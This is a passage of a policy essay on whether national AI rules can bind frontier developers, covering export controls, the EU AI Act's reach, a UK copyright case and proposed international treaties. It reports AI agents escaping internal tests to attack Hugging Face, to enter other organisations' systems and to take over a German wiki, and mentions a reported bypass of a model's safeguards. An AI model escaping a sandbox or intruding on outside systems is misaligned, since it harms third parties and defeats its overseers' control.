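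### The order to Anthropic, June 2026

Anthropic had reason to be unhappy with Washington before June. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

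At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that the evidence so far was only verbal. Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall. It could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer that day.

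Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he required a licence for sending either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

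Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, he wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, which ended what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. One customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the lawsuit did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls.

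Lawyers doubted that the bureau had power over remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau this power, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had it. These doubts would be of little help to a developer moving abroad, because they concern customers who use a model without receiving its weights, whereas the developer would be sending the weights themselves.

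The episode supports Redwood's argument about speed and compliance. One official restricted a leading developer's best models with a single letter, and the company obeyed the same day despite the legal doubts. The episode is weaker evidence about whether the government would stop a company from leaving, because Anthropic did not try to leave. The order also covered only two models, so Anthropic could still export the rest.

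### Austria's offer

Alexander Pröll's proposal that Europe host Anthropic became public on 28 June, two days before Lutnick lifted the controls. In his letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, he offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suit this company". Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that he did not say how Europe could host the company and acknowledged that people would be sceptical. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

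The list did not include chips. A European Anthropic might have had the capital to buy some, but only from suppliers that Washington could pressure. The order that prompted the invitation also created a more immediate obstacle to accepting it. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations count a company incorporated outside the United States as a foreign person. On the wording of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to its own new European company.

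The end of the controls removed both that obstacle and the immediate reason for the offer. Pröll's letter is evidence that a European government wanted a frontier developer, which Redwood doesn't deny, but it is little evidence about whether Anthropic could have gone. The company has since looked abroad for computing instead of relocating. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* mentions plans for Canada, and ACS's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* describes a proposed site in Queensland where Anthropic would be the main long-term tenant.

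### A "tremendous tax"

On 20 November 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, then immediately said they could if they paid a tax (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said his administration would block a project in Finland, where Google had announced a $15 billion investment that included three data centres.

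Trump named no legal basis, and Tom's Hardware points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, although the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. If Redwood has read the tariff ruling correctly, IEEPA allows prohibitions but not taxes, so it would be a better basis for the ban Trump mentioned first than for the tax. In the days after the announcement, the press reported no tax rate, timetable or order putting the tax into effect, and TechRadar described it as just "a threat".

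The statement supports Redwood's case as evidence of political will. A president who objects to Google building in Finland, a friendly country, would be very unlikely to let a whole company leave. Redwood had also predicted that even a gradual move abroad would provoke a government backlash.

The projects he was objecting to are evidence that leading developers can leave. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all expanding in India, where planned investment in data centres is nearly $160 billion, according to Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat*. Companies build abroad to give nearby customers faster service and to comply with laws that require data to stay in the country. They also face growing local opposition to data centres at home. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, added that keeping all the infrastructure in one country makes it vulnerable. Some of these data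 centres could train frontier models, though not all will, and companies were planning them openly.

A tax would raise the price of building abroad but, unlike an export ban, would leave the decision to the company. The company might still build there and pay the tax if domestic rules or power shortages would cost it more. Google's data centres in Finland would still belong to an American company, so building them would not put Google beyond the US government's authority.

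## The case that rules can reach models built elsewhere

A government can keep a developer under its law by stopping it from leaving or by setting rules for access to the government's market. Market-access rules still apply after a laboratory has moved, as long as it keeps selling in the territory.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In her account, a jurisdiction can regulate companies worldwide without any treaty when five conditions hold:

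1. Its market is so large that companies will pay a good deal to stay in it.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce the rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than other countries' rules, so a product that meets them is usually legal everywhere.
4. The rules attach to something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay put, while capital can leave.
5. Companies find it impractical or expensive to make a separate version for that market.

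The last condition determines whether the rule affects people outside the EU. Suppose a company earns 40 a year from Europe. Applying an EU rule to its product everywhere costs 10, and making a separate European version costs 15, so the company applies the rule worldwide. If a software switch cuts the cost of the European version to 4, the company changes the product only in Europe. If both approaches would cost more than 40, it does better to leave the European market.

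Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic count on revenue from European customers, who will not move elsewhere. The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful. The unit that evaluates models had 36 employees a few days before the EU's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Whether developers make separate versions depends on the rule. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so a rule about training data or testing before release tends to change the model that everybody gets. But a developer can easily add a label or switch off a feature for one country, much as Facebook set different terms for users outside Europe.

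### A forecast from 2022

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two ways EU rules spread. In a de facto Brussels effect, companies change the products they offer in other countries. In a de jure effect, other governments adopt similar rules. The difference matters a great deal for relocation, because a company that follows EU rules worldwide can stop when it no longer wants the European market, while a foreign government that copies the rules removes one place a developer might have moved to.

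When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted both effects for parts of the EU's AI regulation. They expected the Brussels effect to be more significant than a "Washington effect" or a "Beijing effect".

The evidence since then on companies is mixed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by signing, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks become unacceptable. A safeguard built into a model would protect users everywhere. However, both companies had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so the code may have recorded what they were already doing.

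California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, though New York amended its law to resemble California's rather than the EU's. The comparison with Washington also looks weaker than it did in 2022, because the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 took two models away from customers around the world within hours, which no EU rule has done. However, that order was an export control on two named products, which is a different kind of influence from a standard that companies choose to adopt.

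Much of the forecast remains untested. The proposal that Siegmann and Anderljung studied dealt mostly with "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the EU has postponed the requirements for those uses. The Commission also dropped its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models later, and they became enforceable only in August 2026.

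### What triggers each law

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available there, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. A developer that trains a model in Texas and has its headquarters in San Francisco therefore has a provider's duties if it places that model on the EU market.

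For AI systems, which are products built on models, the Act applies to a foreign company if the system's output is used in the Union. A recruitment agency in Toronto that uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Madrid could be covered even if it sells no software in Europe.

The Act reaches furthest into training itself through its copyright rules. EU law lets rights holders opt out of data mining of their work, and the European Commission's *Recital 106* calls on every provider in the EU market to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the training took place. Its stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes this as a measure against regulatory arbitrage that leaves an "extraterritorial gap", because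 copyright law normally doesn't apply across borders.

If a developer trained a model in Japan, where the copying may be lawful, a French photographer would struggle to sue it in Paris over that copying. The Commission could still penalise the developer for selling the model in France without a policy on opt-outs. The extent of this power is unsettled, partly because the wording on training abroad is in a recital, which explains a law and cannot create a duty by itself. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out that this wording refers explicitly to the copyright policy. The Act's separate duty to publish a summary of the training data has no such wording.

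California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of a developer does not mention California. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

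A state's courts can hear a case against a company only if the company has some connection with the state, and this applies to Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315. Sales in the state will often be enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A developer with no office, staff or customers in the state would be much harder to pursue.

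| Law | What triggers it | Does moving the training escape it? | Does moving the headquarters escape it? | Does ending local sales escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Making a model available on the EU market | No | No | Mostly, though using a system's output in the EU can trigger other duties |
| EU AI Act, copyright policy | Making a model available on the EU market | No, if courts follow recital 106 | No | Yes |
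| California SB 53 | Training a model above the compute threshold, anywhere | No | Not while the company does business in California | Not on the wording, but a company with no ties to California would be hard to sue |
| New York RAISE Act (2025 text) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York | Only if nobody deploys or operates the model there | No | Only if nobody develops or operates the model there |

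Under any of these laws, a company that keeps the same customers achieves very little by moving its training abroad, which is the kind of relocation people usually warn about.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Under British law, the place of training does matter, because copying infringes British copyright only if it happens in Britain. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The court therefore never decided whether training on the photographs would have been unlawful, and the judge stated this in her later order, Mondaq reports.

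Getty kept a second argument, based on Britain's ban on importing an "infringing copy". That term can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that Getty argued the model's weights met this test, so distributing them in Britain was unlawful. The High Court rejected the argument in November 2025, reasoning that the model did not store the photographs and so was not a copy of them.

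The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The judge who granted it said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. A win for Getty would bring British copyright law much closer to a market-access rule, because a developer could train anywhere but could not freely bring the resulting weights into Britain. If Getty loses, developers will still be able to avoid British copyright law by training abroad, unless Parliament changes the law.

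The judge did find Stability liable for a limited, past infringement of Getty's trade marks, which had appeared in images the model generated. Training the model abroad protected Stability from the law about copying but not from the trade mark claim, which depended on what reached users in Britain.

Whatever Stability's reasons for training abroad, the case shows that if a rule applies only to training within a country, a developer that trains elsewhere has a complete defence.

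### Models that nobody sells

The main gap in a market-access rule is that it does not cover models a laboratory uses only internally. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

A developer and a regulator could each find support in Recital 97 on whether the Act's duties cover models that a company uses itself. In the text given by ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the duties begin when the provider places a model on the market, which includes building it into a product that the provider sells. They do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. But models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The next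 sentence, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, excludes models used solely for research before they reach the market.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argues that the EU's AI Act covers most internal use. Frontier companies normally build their internal models into working systems with tools and permissions, and Apollo Research says that a model integrated like this counts as placed on the market. The argument is plausible for a laboratory in Paris but weaker for one in San Francisco, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use is limited to use "in the Union". An American company that runs an unreleased model only for its own engineers in the United States seems to fall outside that definition.

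California's SB 53 does better at covering internal use. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It can require this because it applies when a developer trains a model, not when it sells one. But California can enforce the duty mainly because the companies are there, so although SB 53 reaches further into developers' internal work than the other laws do, it also depends more on those developers staying.

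The gap became real in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent in an internal hacking test used an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

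The Commission has given two different answers on whether the Act covers such incidents. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

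The official's interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. An agent that breaks into a server has not been offered for sale as a product, and people don't normally call an escape "testing in real-world conditions". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the point because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The Commission's case would be easier to make if the model were already on sale in Europe, because its provider would then have continuing duties to assess and reduce its risks.

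### Withholding the product

In June 2024 Apple said it would delay several features in the EU, including its Apple Intelligence tools, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The tools reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its licences for later multimodal Llama models withheld rights from companies and individuals based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products others built on them.

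Apple's complaint was about competition rules and Meta's dispute was largely about data protection, so neither company was reacting mainly to the AI Act. Still, the two cases show that the threat to withhold a product is more credible than the threat to move a laboratory, since Meta could withhold its product by changing a licence.

A market-access rule can do little about a model that its developer is willing to keep out of the market. Meta withheld its models from Europe but still trained them, so Europeans lost a product while the risk to everyone else stayed the same. Keeping a biased hiring tool out of Europe protects Europeans, but keeping out an agent that attacks computers over the internet protects them much less, because the agent can reach a European server from a data centre in Texas.

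Developers lose customers when they withhold or delay a product in Europe, which gives them a reason not to do it often. Apple's delay lasted less than a year. A company that needs sales to pay for its next training run will accept a fair amount of paperwork before it gives up the European market, though a very capable model used privately might be worth more to its developer than those sales.

### The EU's 2026 delay

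A rule can also lose its reach because the government that wrote it changes its mind. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which set new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the US government had objected to EU technology rules in general, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

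The delay did not extend to frontier models. The Omnibus left in place the August 2026 start of enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The EU also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

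So the EU gave way on rules that affected a very large number of ordinary businesses, many of them European, but kept those that affected a few AI developers, most of them foreign. This mildly supports the view that market-access rules can bind frontier companies, but it may only mean that the frontier rules had not yet cost anyone very much.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year its AI Office could only talk to providers informally. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

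The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents some of the providers, so the earlier date is more likely to be right. Some requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, with Chinese firms among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

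The duty to report serious incidents has been the hardest test so far, and OpenAI's record is mixed. Soares reports that the company did not file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It did file one about a dormant German-language wiki that its agents occupied for two months and filled with roughly 18,000 posts. The Commission would not tell The Next Web when it received that report (*OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the wiki incident dated from the spring.

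Although the report was late, a market-access rule in Brussels produced information about a Californian company that American law, including California's own, did not require. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events. California's SB 53, for example, treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

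But the Commission depends heavily on what the companies choose to tell it. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

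The European Commission could open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the Commission might treat the agent escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg adds that the investigations could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

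The Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer under the Act or taken a model off the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that a provider could respond by saying it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and switched to another. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions from California, so the Act clearly reaches them to that extent. If the Commission demands changes to how they test unreleased models, they will have good grounds to argue that Article 2 puts those tests outside the Act, and a court may have to decide.

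## The case that only joint rules hold

A country can keep its own developers at home and set conditions for selling in its market, and still face harm from models built and used elsewhere. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways this could happen. Thieves could copy a model and run it anywhere, someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed, and AI-written phishing messages can reach people in any country. A government that restricts its own developers bears the burden of those restrictions but is still exposed to harm from developers elsewhere.

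An invented example shows why each government might wait for the others. Suppose two equal countries both build frontier AI. A country that restricts it loses 10 units but lowers the expected harm in each country by 6. If only one country acts, it loses 10 and gains 6, a net loss of 4, while the other gains 6 and loses nothing. If both act, each loses 10 and gains 12, so each ends up 2 better off. But each would be 6 better off if only the other acted, so neither acts. Leakage makes acting alone even less attractive. If half the restricted work reappeared abroad and was just as risky, a country acting alone would gain 3 instead of 6, for a net loss of 7.

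The result depends on how much of the benefit goes to the country that passes the rule. If the rule prevented 11 units of harm there, that country would gain by passing it whatever the other country did. A rule against biased hiring tools is probably like this, because most of the people it protects live in the country that passes it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, apply the argument to a complete halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

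Neither estimate depends on work moving abroad. The Chinese company could continue as before, with a leakage rate of zero, and still catch up in six months. A lone pause could therefore lower total risk for a while and still fail to prevent what it was meant to prevent. The case for joint rules thus differs from the claim that local rules backfire, and is harder to refute with evidence that few developers move.

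### Which rules need to be international

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their point that arbitrage is harder to address without strong international coordination favours joint rules. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Joint rules probably make early mistakes more harmful, because a government can repeal its own bad rule but needs other governments' consent to change a treaty.

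Cooperation is itself expensive, and some AI problems don't need it. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from this point and assess nine areas of policy on data, computing and models. They use four factors that give governments a reason to act together. One is regulatory arbitrage, and the others are:

- Cross-border externalities are effects on people outside the country where the decision was made.
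- Uneven governance capacity means that some governments lack the staff and expertise to regulate AI by themselves.
- Interoperability is how well different countries' rules and systems work together.

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits in international oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Oversight needs to be international because the customer, the building and the chips can each fall under a different government's rules, as when Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

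Only externalities (harm that crosses borders) and arbitrage (moving work to avoid a rule) support the claim that a rule fails when one country adopts it alone. If a government lacks inspectors, others can lend it some. If countries' reporting forms are incompatible, regulators can agree on a common one, and a country that requires reports before then still gets useful information. But one country's cap on dangerous training could fail because both the harm and the work can cross the border.

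### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write agreed minimum standards into law and have a regulator able to enforce them. They borrow from the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

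In the version they sketch, countries would license models trained with more than a set amount of computing, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Their example threshold for a model is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in California's SB 53, though they expect to adjust it over time. A data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would have to account for the chips it bought, refuse to serve unlicensed AI companies, and report customers training frontier models.

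A small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. Countries that could not afford their own technical agency could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. The scheme would cover only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues think private companies lead the field and military agreements take too long. A government could therefore avoid certification by putting a frontier project under its own military or intelligence services.

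Member countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export specialised chips to it. The EU's AI Act lets a Texan developer sell in Europe if the developer itself complies, but under certification even a careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its government failed to qualify. That would be harsh on the developer, but it would give every AI exporter in the country a reason to demand better regulation.

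The scheme would rely on the same penalties to deal with a country that offers itself as a host. A laboratory that moved there would lose sales to members and have trouble buying chips. Members might be tempted to keep trading with the host and leave others to punish it. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept buying would risk its own certificate. They also suggest the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. Reciprocal capital rules in banking and charges on carbon-intensive imports are milder forms of such pressure.

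This should work well against a small host that depends on foreign chips and customers, but it would work much less well against the United States or China, which have large markets of their own. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left the scheme, others might follow until it weakened or collapsed.

National regulators would do most of the detection, by checking that a company had run its declared project on its declared hardware. The IAIO would assess the regulators. Trager and colleagues don't want it to inspect the leading companies directly, because its staff could learn technical secrets that rivals want. But without those inspections, the IAIO would have little direct evidence if a government passed good laws and then overlooked violations by its favourite company. Members could run their own checks on each other, as the American aviation regulator does with foreign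 aviation authorities.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. If a developer used a model only inside the company, there would be nothing to import, and members would have to rely on withholding chips.

### MIRI's draft agreement

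Scher and colleagues want governments to stop development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty would make the United States and China the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. They expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly every other country.

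The draft limits training by the number of operations:

- Developers could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without asking anyone.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10^23 would be illegal.

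DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ceiling is lower than what developers have already used. Scher and colleagues set it low because better methods will get more out of the same amount of computing. Under the approval rule, either country's inspectors could block a rival's training run for commercial reasons.

Countries would also have to find their chips. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the lower limit, but breaking the upper one would be impractical.

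Better methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years it would be a ninth, so the two-year job would take about 81 days. They therefore also propose banning research that advances frontier AI, though they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

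Inspectors would look for undeclared data centres using chip sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. At declared sites they could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

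By their arithmetic, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 ceiling in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. A cheat could therefore break the treaty fairly easily and still struggle to build a frontier model, unless better methods had cut the computing required. This is why the research ban matters so much to the design. It is also the hardest part to verify, because researchers can work without a large stock of chips.

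Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This could hurt those countries, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, though members could ban that too.

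Under the draft, members could withhold chips from a country that invited developers in. If that did not stop it, they could impose sanctions and visa bans, and could eventually use other means to "disrupt" the project. A developer would also struggle to bring its own hardware, because moving chips between countries would require 14 days' notice and approval. These measures go much further than lost sales, so the draft deals with relocation more directly than certification does. It also covers models that nobody sells. But members would have to be willing to confront the host, possibly by force, over a system that did not yet exist.

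Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, could expose sensitive information, and would create powers that governments might abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

Most companies' risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, although 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks the year before. In July, employees called for a change of pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that by September, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks.

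That month President Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next talks due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

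InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel on AI incidents and did not explain which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to be used for different incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the countries would likely use it if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. That incident would fit Triolo's description, but perhaps not Chan's.

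In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were establishing a channel for dialogue on AI and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such exchanges could improve testing in both countries. But they would not limit anyone's training or penalize a country for hosting a developer escaping restrictions elsewhere.

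Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. If he is right, MIRI's agreement cannot begin soon, because it needs both countries from the start. Certification could begin among American or European allies, but it would then leave out China, one of the two countries where most frontier development happens.

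### Years of negotiation

The obvious objection to waiting for joint rules is that they take a long time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991. Talks of the same length starting at the September summit would end in 2035. A government that expects dangerous systems before then, and refuses to act without the others, would have no protection when those systems arrived.

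Some joint arrangements are quicker to set up. Trager and colleagues think countries could agree on the structure of a certification body within six months of a summit, leaving the standards for later. They also point out that governments created the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe without a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be one of those measures.

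Both the certification scheme and the incident channel need national rules first. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries have begun to regulate at home, since a certifier needs laws and regulators to assess. Triolo told VOA that both governments would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents before the governments could agree on when to warn each other. An American reporting law would therefore help the joint channel even if the United States acted alone.

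A national rule can also create support for a joint one. Companies that already face strict rules want their foreign competitors to face them too. According to Trager and colleagues, this is believed to have helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. But companies can also lobby against the rule at home, which may be easier than persuading other countries to adopt it.

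To decide between the two positions, researchers would need to compare how quickly other governments copy a rule with how quickly foreign developers cancel out its benefit. If the benefit of an American pause lasted six months and China joined after four, the United States would have been right to act first. If China joined after three years, or never, the advocates of joint rules would be right about pauses. Other governments would have much more time to copy a reporting duty, because developers can keep working under it.

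The reasons that governments give would also matter. If Chinese officials cited an American restriction when they introduced their own, that would be evidence that one country's rule can lead to a joint one. If the Chinese government gave its developers more money and chips because it saw a chance to overtake the United States, that would be evidence that moving first makes agreement harder. Researchers would need to know what China had planned beforehand, since a government that was already going to regulate or spend more would look as though it was responding to the United States.

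## When moving costs less than complying

A national rule gives a developer a financial reason to leave only if obeying it costs more than going. A company that cares only about money will move when

cost of complying + cost of delay > cost of moving + lost sales + lost access to staff, suppliers and capital

The left side is what the company pays if it stays and obeys the rule. The right side is what it gives up by leaving, assuming its government lets it go.

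### One developer, three rules

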